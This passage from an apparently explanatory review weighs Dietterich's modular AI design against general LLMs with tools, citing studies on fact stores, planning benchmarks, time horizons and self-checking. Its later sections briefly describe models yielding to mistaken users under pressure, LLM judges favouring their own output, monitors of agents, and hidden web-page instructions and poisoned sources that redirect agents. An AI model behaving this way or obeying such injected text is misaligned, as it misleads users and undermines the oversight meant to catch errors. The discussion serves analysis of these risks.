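$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

The median overlap was 0.15 between the circuits for two formal tasks and 0.11 between those for a formal and a functional task, so the models had no single language region like the one in the brain. The researchers then ran each circuit on the other tasks, scoring it 1 if it did as well as the whole model and 0 if it contributed nothing. Formal circuits had a median score of 0.11 on other formal tasks, and functional circuits had 0.14 on other functional tasks. When the circuit and the task were of different types, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. These differences are small, but the formal tasks did group together, more clearly when the researchers analysed individual neurons.

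Ordinary training therefore seems to produce a weak version of the division, at least in small models. Hanna and colleagues note that some neuroscientists also dispute the account of the brain. The brain shows that a modular design can work, but not that AI needs one. The practical benefits are a stronger argument for Dietterich's proposal, because even a perfect division inside a network would not give an editor a list of facts to correct.

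Others have drawn similar lessons from the brain. Dietterich cites *Deep Learning Needs a Prefrontal Cortex*, a 2020 paper by Russin, O'Reilly and the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The prefrontal cortex is a brain region important for planning and control.

### Attempts to build the factual store

Dietterich would model the factual part on NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which Tom Mitchell and colleagues ran from 2010 to 2018. NELL extracted triples from text and weighed the evidence for and against each one. It also extended its own ontology and inferred new relations. In his slides, Dietterich calls for a new NELL that uses LLMs.

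He mentions two ways LLMs could help. One is to extract triples from an LLM with prompts and fill-in-the-blank questions, though the graph would contain the LLM's mistakes. The other is to have an LLM read documents, for which he cites a 2024 paper by Zhang and Soh, *Extract, Define, Canonicalize*. Canonicalizing means giving equivalent relations a single name, for instance when one article says that Scripps "owns" a station and another says that the station "belongs to" Scripps.

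If the graph holds the facts, the language part might not need to be very large. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) propose compact models that handle language and leave facts to external tools. They tested 23 existing models, ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Scores for recalling facts rose more than twice as steeply with size as scores for language skill. For instance, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.69 on language and 0.40 on recall, while OLMo-2-32B, ten times its size, scored 0.71 and 0.58.

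They conclude that language skill levels off at moderate sizes. Their significance tests don't really establish this, because the gain from medium to large models wasn't significant for factual recall either. The language tests were also fairly basic, and nobody had trained these models to leave facts out.

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell University (2025) built something close to the querying half of Dietterich's scheme. They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, trained a smaller annotator model on the results, and ran that model over a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. This produced 54.6 million triples and a copy of the text in which a database query precedes each fact.

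They then trained a network on this text with one change to the usual objective. If *M* is the set of positions that hold values returned by the database, the network minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where *xₜ* is the token at position *t*. The sum skips *M*, so the network gets no reward for memorizing the values. In a sentence about KTNV-TV, it would learn to write "It is owned by" and the query (KTNV-TV, owner), but not to predict "Scripps". When someone uses the model, a program runs each query and inserts the closest match from the database.

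The model, which has 382 million parameters, wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the claims were supported, as measured by FActScore. An ordinary model with the same design and training text scored 14.0%, and Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. Basic language understanding did not suffer. Deleting a fact's entries made the model forget it and did not damage other abilities the way retraining did.

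Still, about two thirds of the claims lacked support, so the results fall far short of the "no hallucinations" on Dietterich's slide. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the queries make training and use more expensive and that their triples cover only simple facts about particular things. On a separate test of completing factual statements, a conventional RAG system beat a version of their model by 75.8% to 58.7%, perhaps because whole articles contain more information than triples.

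In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the triples in the store with short pieces of text, each linked to its source document. The network queries the store with a vector, a list of numbers taken from its internal state, instead of writing out an entity and a relation. They tested a model with 360 million parameters and a store of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of an ordinary model that has the same design and training text.

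| Test | Ordinary model | With the store | Store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (obscure people and things) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified (difficult short questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The drop in the last column shows that many facts had moved out of the network. The drawback is that without its store, the model generally recalls fewer facts than an ordinary one. The gain was largest on obscure subjects, where the birthday test had shown LLMs to be weakest. A conventional model with nearly five times the parameters and over a hundred times the training text scored higher on TriviaQA, with 45.1%, but only 24.0% on PopQA.

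The SimpleQA score is about level with GPT-4o mini's and above Claude Sonnet 4.5's. That is impressive for such a small network, but SimpleQA is meant to measure what models recall unaided, and this network could look up facts while the other two models relied on memory.

Most of the remaining errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry. The model also failed to look things up when it should have, and forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. Feldman and colleagues have so far tested only small models, mostly on the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, but they also enlarged the store to 2.2 billion entries by adding web text, which made the model much better at predicting such text.

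This design lacks some of what Dietterich wanted from a graph. A program cannot easily chain loose pieces of text or check them for contradictions. The store has an entry for each marked passage, so if ten articles name KTNV-TV's owner, an editor may have to change ten entries. The parts are also not fully interchangeable, because the index consists of vectors from one particular network, and how to adapt it after that network is trained further is an open problem. Dietterich's scheme also requires a system that learns to write updates as it reads, which neither Cornell system does.

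The Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University have tried a different kind of memory at a larger scale. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a table of learned vectors inside an LLM. The model fetches vectors based on the last two or three tokens and weights them based on the wider context. This reduces the processing needed for familiar phrases. For example, one LLM needed about six layers to get from reading "Wales" as a country to recognizing "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a person, which a lookup could in principle do in one step.

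Cheng and colleagues gave 5.7 billion of a model's 26.7 billion parameters to the table and compared that model with one that had no table but was the same size and used the same amount of computation. The model with the table scored 5.0 percentage points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA, and only 0.2 points higher on PopQA. They argue that the table frees the rest of the network for harder work. This supports the general idea of separating lookup from reasoning, but Engram isn't the store that Dietterich has in mind, because it holds numbers instead of statements, so nobody can open it and correct a fact such as who owns KTNV-TV.

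### The difficulties he concedes

The knowledge graph Dietterich describes assumes that there is one coherent, true account of the world. He acknowledges that people disagree about the truth, that scientific evidence can be inconclusive and that cultures differ. He suggests building separate "micro-worlds", each internally consistent, or attaching an argument from evidence to every assertion. Either would make the graph more complicated than a list of triples. With micro-worlds, the system would also have to determine which one a question belongs to.

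The system would also have to judge how trustworthy its sources are. Dietterich points out that Google has a team that rates the trustworthiness of websites, that search engines have always had to fight spammers, and that LLM-generated text is making the problem worse. He mentions combining evidence from several sources and, more tentatively, using digital signatures. A signature can confirm who published a claim, but not that it is true. If a false triple gets into the graph, the system will repeat it consistently and cite a source for it.

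Some knowledge doesn't fit into triples at all. One example is a general rule, such as that a company owns whatever its subsidiaries own:

$$\text{owns}(x,y) \wedge \text{owns}(y,z) \Rightarrow \text{owns}(x,z)$$

A general rule applies to any *x*, *y* and *z*, whereas a triple is about particular things. Actions are another gap, because a planner needs to know their preconditions, results, side effects and costs. For instance, a company must own a station before selling it, and no longer owns it afterwards. Dietterich also lists ongoing processes, such as water filling a container or a battery discharging. A triple can give the battery's charge at one moment but not how it changes. Researchers have long had other ways to represent rules and actions, so these gaps don't necessarily defeat the proposal, but the factual store would have to be more than a knowledge graph.

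The metacognitive part is the least developed. Dietterich says only that it would check that outputs are socially acceptable and ethically appropriate, and coordinate planning, reasoning, memory and language. He doesn't explain how it would recognize an unethical answer, or whether its standards would be easier to inspect than those of RLHF. He also doesn't list detecting when the system lacks knowledge among its tasks. A knowledge graph can return "unknown", but the system must first determine when to query it, and the Cornell model often failed at that step.

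*A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* describes a working example with a narrower purpose. SAMI, a social agent in Georgia Tech's online master's program in computer science, has had more than 11,000 users over ten semesters, and they often asked it to correct or update its knowledge base. Its designers added a metacognitive layer that uses an explicit model of SAMI's tasks, methods and knowledge to find the task that needs revision. The layer acts on users' requests, so users still have to notice the errors.

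## The case for one general model with tools

Dietterich's opponents can accept most of what he says about existing LLMs and still reject his remedy. Their main reason is that, historically, researchers who built human ideas about thinking into their systems have tended to lose to researchers who trained more general systems with more computing power. The best-known version of this argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton (2019). He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end "by a large margin".

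Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. Most researchers have worked as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is about the only way to improve a system. But over a slightly longer period than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for instance, relied on massive search rather than on a human understanding of the game.

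On this view, the eight boxes in Dietterich's diagram are one more human theory of how thinking divides into parts. Training can arrive at a different division, or none, if that works better, while a fixed diagram rules this out.

Sutton's argument challenges Dietterich's modular design most on planning and reasoning, because a system can get better at both through practice. The argument applies less to factual knowledge. Dietterich wants the system to learn facts from text, so he is not asking people to write down what they know. And computation alone cannot reveal a fact such as who owns KTNV-TV, which somebody has to record.

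### What today's agents settle

The opponents also argue that a network can hand any task it does badly to a tool. Dietterich covers early versions of this in his Kenya slides. Toolformer, an LLM, learned to call a calendar, a web search and a calculator. PaLM-E was trained on text, images and robot actions, and could output either text or robot commands. A single network thus took in some of the non-linguistic knowledge that Dietterich's own design leaves unaddressed. He lists objections to RAG and RLHF on his slides, but none to these systems.

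Most tool-using systems in 2026 are agents, which are LLMs running in a loop. The LLM writes a request to a tool, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the LLM selects the next step. The tools typically include web search, a place to run code and files for keeping notes. These correspond roughly to the components Dietterich proposes for factual knowledge, formal reasoning and episodic memory.

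Unlike the system Dietterich proposes, an agent has a central LLM that stores facts about the world in its weights. Suppose someone asks an agent who owns KTNV-TV after the imaginary sale to Newco. If the agent searches, it will probably find the new owner. If it doesn't, it will answer from its weights and may well say Scripps. In Dietterich's scheme, the network would never have learned that Scripps owned the station, so it would have to look up the owner. He also has a metacognitive component coordinate the parts, whereas in an agent the LLM does it.

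Agents support Dietterich's view that a network works better with separate tools than alone. But developers got these benefits without removing the facts from the network or building a separate coordinator, which supports his opponents.

### Planning

Planning is the best test of the disagreement because a program can check every answer. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, along with the conditions each action requires and its effects. In Blocksworld, a standard example, the planner must rearrange blocks into given stacks and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it.

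Dietterich's evidence that LLMs plan badly comes from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023). They tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 34%. Of 50 people who each tried one of the problems, 39 succeeded. GPT-4 solved 14% of 200 problems about moving packages by truck and plane.

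Valmeekam and colleagues then disguised Blocksworld by renaming its actions, so that "pickup" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The logic was unchanged, so the new names would not affect a conventional planning program. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 problems in the original version but only one in the disguised version. They concluded that its successes probably came from matching familiar patterns rather than from reasoning.

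GPT-4 did much better when VAL, the plan checker that Dietterich mentions, reported the errors in its plans. The researchers took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed in each domain and let it try again for up to 15 rounds, with VAL checking each plan. It solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of the package problems, usually within three or four rounds. It solved only 10% of the disguised Blocksworld problems, a result missing from Dietterich's slide about the "big improvement".

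If those failures were typical, one can estimate the success rate of the combined system. With a first-try success rate of *p* and a repair rate of *r*, it is

$$p + (1-p)\,r$$

That gives about 88% for Blocksworld, 74% for packages and 14% for disguised Blocksworld. So in 2023, a modular system turned a poor planner into a fairly good one, but only when the names of things contained some hints.

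More recent models do not need the help. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems in eight domains. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. The LLMs had no tools, and VAL checked their final plans but gave them no feedback. For comparison, the researchers ran conventional planners, including winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

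| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best conventional planner, and nearly as many when random strings replaced all the names. Its written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognized a disguised puzzle, such as Sokoban, from its structure. Recognition cannot account for the whole result, because in the four domains it never recognized, the number of problems it solved fell only from 141 to 134 when the names were replaced.

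Its lead was uneven. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, against 31 for the best conventional planner, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, against 34. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while the LLMs needed large clusters of specialized chips. Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan rather than any valid one.

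This is close to what Sutton would predict. A general method with far more computation caught up with specialized programs within about two years, and GPT-5's jump probably came from its training on problems that require reasoning. But conventional planners rely on search, which Sutton also counts as a general method, so the result doesn't clearly favor learning over design. Still, Dietterich's claim that LLMs are poor planners is out of date for problems of this kind, and so is the argument that a system needs a separate planner because its LLM cannot plan.

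The argument for a separate checker is stronger. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and an LLM, unlike a conventional planner, doesn't guarantee that its plans are valid. Anyone who wants to act on a plan from an LLM still needs a program like VAL to check it.

Mathematics shows how much such a pairing can achieve. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. The result came with a proof in Lean, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Lean is a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Readers therefore don't have to trust the model, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, because Lean cannot check that.

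In such a pairing, a general model proposes answers and a small, separate program checks them. Dietterich's diagram has a box for formal reasoning, but he describes it as one of the parts that work out the answer. The planning results suggest that a separate part may be more useful for checking answers than for producing them.

### Longer and messier work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed this horizon doubling every four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements to much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows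 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Long software tasks require planning, remembering earlier steps and recovering from mistakes, so these results are good evidence that one LLM can combine several of the functions that Dietterich separates.

Task length is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length, so the problem mainly affects comparisons that involve short tasks.

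A more serious doubt is that the results may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's scale were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those estimates partly by converting from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

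This may be partly because of how developers train models. Newsroom America, discussing METR's results, points out that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. External checkers used in training therefore contribute to a general model's skill even when it later works without them, and the skill is less dependable on tasks for which no checker exists.

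None of this compares an agent with the kind of modular system Dietterich wants, because nobody has built one that could attempt the same tasks.

### How long findings about LLMs last

The planning results raise the wider question of whether a critique based on models from 2022 and 2023 still holds for newer ones. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same test on every model and fitted a trend to the results. They called a finding expired if its effect in September 2026 was at most a fifth of the size reported in the original paper.

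By that standard, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Most had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication.

Large language models have nearly stopped making some errors, such as inventing references. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still do. It is also no longer generally true that language models miscount letters or overlook facts in the middle of a long document.

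The findings that have only weakened are more interesting for Dietterich's case, because several match things his design is meant to fix:

- Models still hallucinate about niche subjects, where his database analogy predicts the most trouble.
- They still show the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot work back from B to A. A knowledge graph that labels ownership in both directions does not have this problem.
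- They still have difficulty with two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, as a program does when it chains triples.
- They still lose track of instructions given over several turns of a conversation, which a situation model would record.

Dietterich's diagnosis has therefore held up better than his examples. The weaknesses that come from storing facts in weights are a more serious concern than any particular failure he shows. Even these weaknesses are shrinking, however, and we can't tell from Queen and Zou's results whether they will level off or disappear. The 50 findings were also chosen partly for being well known, and developers may have worked hardest on those faults.

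Failures that many models share may point to a fundamental limit, but they are not reliable evidence of one. *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Ehud Reiter's blog, suggests that when several obsolete models fail in the same way, the cause may be a basic limitation of the technology. But Valmeekam and colleagues saw poor planning in five OpenAI models and in the open model BLOOM, and what looked like a basic limitation did not last.

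Slow publication adds to the problem. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) gives the example of an April 2026 journal article that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Dietterich did much the same in September 2025 when he showed GPT-4's 40% hallucination rate.

### Whether models catch their own mistakes

An agent that works alone for hours has to notice when it has gone wrong, and to stop and ask when a task is beyond its abilities. Dietterich assigns this monitoring to a separate module. The alternative is for the LLM to review its own work.

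In 2023, using an LLM to verify plans seemed hopeless. Valmeekam and colleagues reported that LLMs were no better at verifying plans than at producing them, so they used VAL, an external plan validator. LLMs have become much better at planning since then, and they have probably improved at verification too.

Evidence is mixed on whether models still drop a correct answer when a user challenges it. Queen and Zou list this problem among the expired findings. But *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, from University of Arizona News, describes research on seven models that gave in to mistaken users, a weakness that may not show up in one-off exchanges. Both could be true if models now keep a correct answer after a single challenge but give it up during a long argument.

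One of the three findings that have grown stronger is that LLMs acting as judges tend to favor their own output. A model grading its own draft is therefore likely to overrate it, and asking it to check again won't remove the bias. VAL and Lean don't have this bias, but they work only on problems that someone has stated formally.

Judgment is harder to test than planning, and METR's results on it are weaker. Models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 rate "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. An agent reviewing its own choices needs the same ability to tell good work from bad when no program can decide.

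These tests and the tests of abstention on factual questions, where each answer doesn't depend on the others, don't measure whether an agent asks for help at the right moment. In a long task, a wrong assumption made in the first hour can look fine until the tenth, but an agent that stopped to ask about every assumption would be of little use.

Developers now commonly use a second LLM to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). This monitor is closer to Dietterich's metacognitive part than anything inside the agent is, but it may share the agent's blind spots because it is also an LLM.

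### Whether separate parts make a system safer

The safety argument for modules is that people can inspect them. That matters more as general models become harder to oversee. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that this is happening with frontier models, partly because they increasingly solve problems without visible reasoning.

Inspecting the parts is not enough, though, because parts that work separately can still fail together. Suppose a user wants to complain about a programme on KMCC, but the situation model records the station as KTNV-TV. The factual store correctly returns KTNV-TV's owner, the planner produces a valid plan for sending a complaint, and the letter goes to the wrong company. The store and the planner would both pass their own tests. Traditional safety engineering therefore also requires a test of the whole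 system.

An external store can also be attacked. Dietterich lists poisoned sources as a weakness of RAG, but his design may be more exposed, since it would write what it reads into a permanent graph. In RAG, a false document does damage only when a search retrieves it, whereas a false triple in the graph could affect every later answer that depends on it, though an editor who discovers the falsehood can delete it. General models with tools face the same threat, because a web page can contain hidden instructions to the agent that reads it. Queen and Zou found that models have become less susceptible to such attacks but not immune.

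Better planning does not help if the goal is wrong. A planner searches for actions that lead to the goal it is given, and VAL checks only that they do. If the goal requires one package to reach London but omits that another must stay in Paris, a plan that moves both is valid. A more capable planner would achieve a harmful goal more effectively, whether it was a separate module or part of an LLM. In Dietterich's proposal, the metacognitive part judges whether outputs are acceptable, but he has specified that part the least.

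Modules do make it easier to find out what went wrong. An engineer investigating the misdirected complaint could open the situation model, see the wrong station and correct the step that recorded it. With a single network, the engineer would have the conversation, any reasoning the model wrote down, and weights that nobody can read in the same way.
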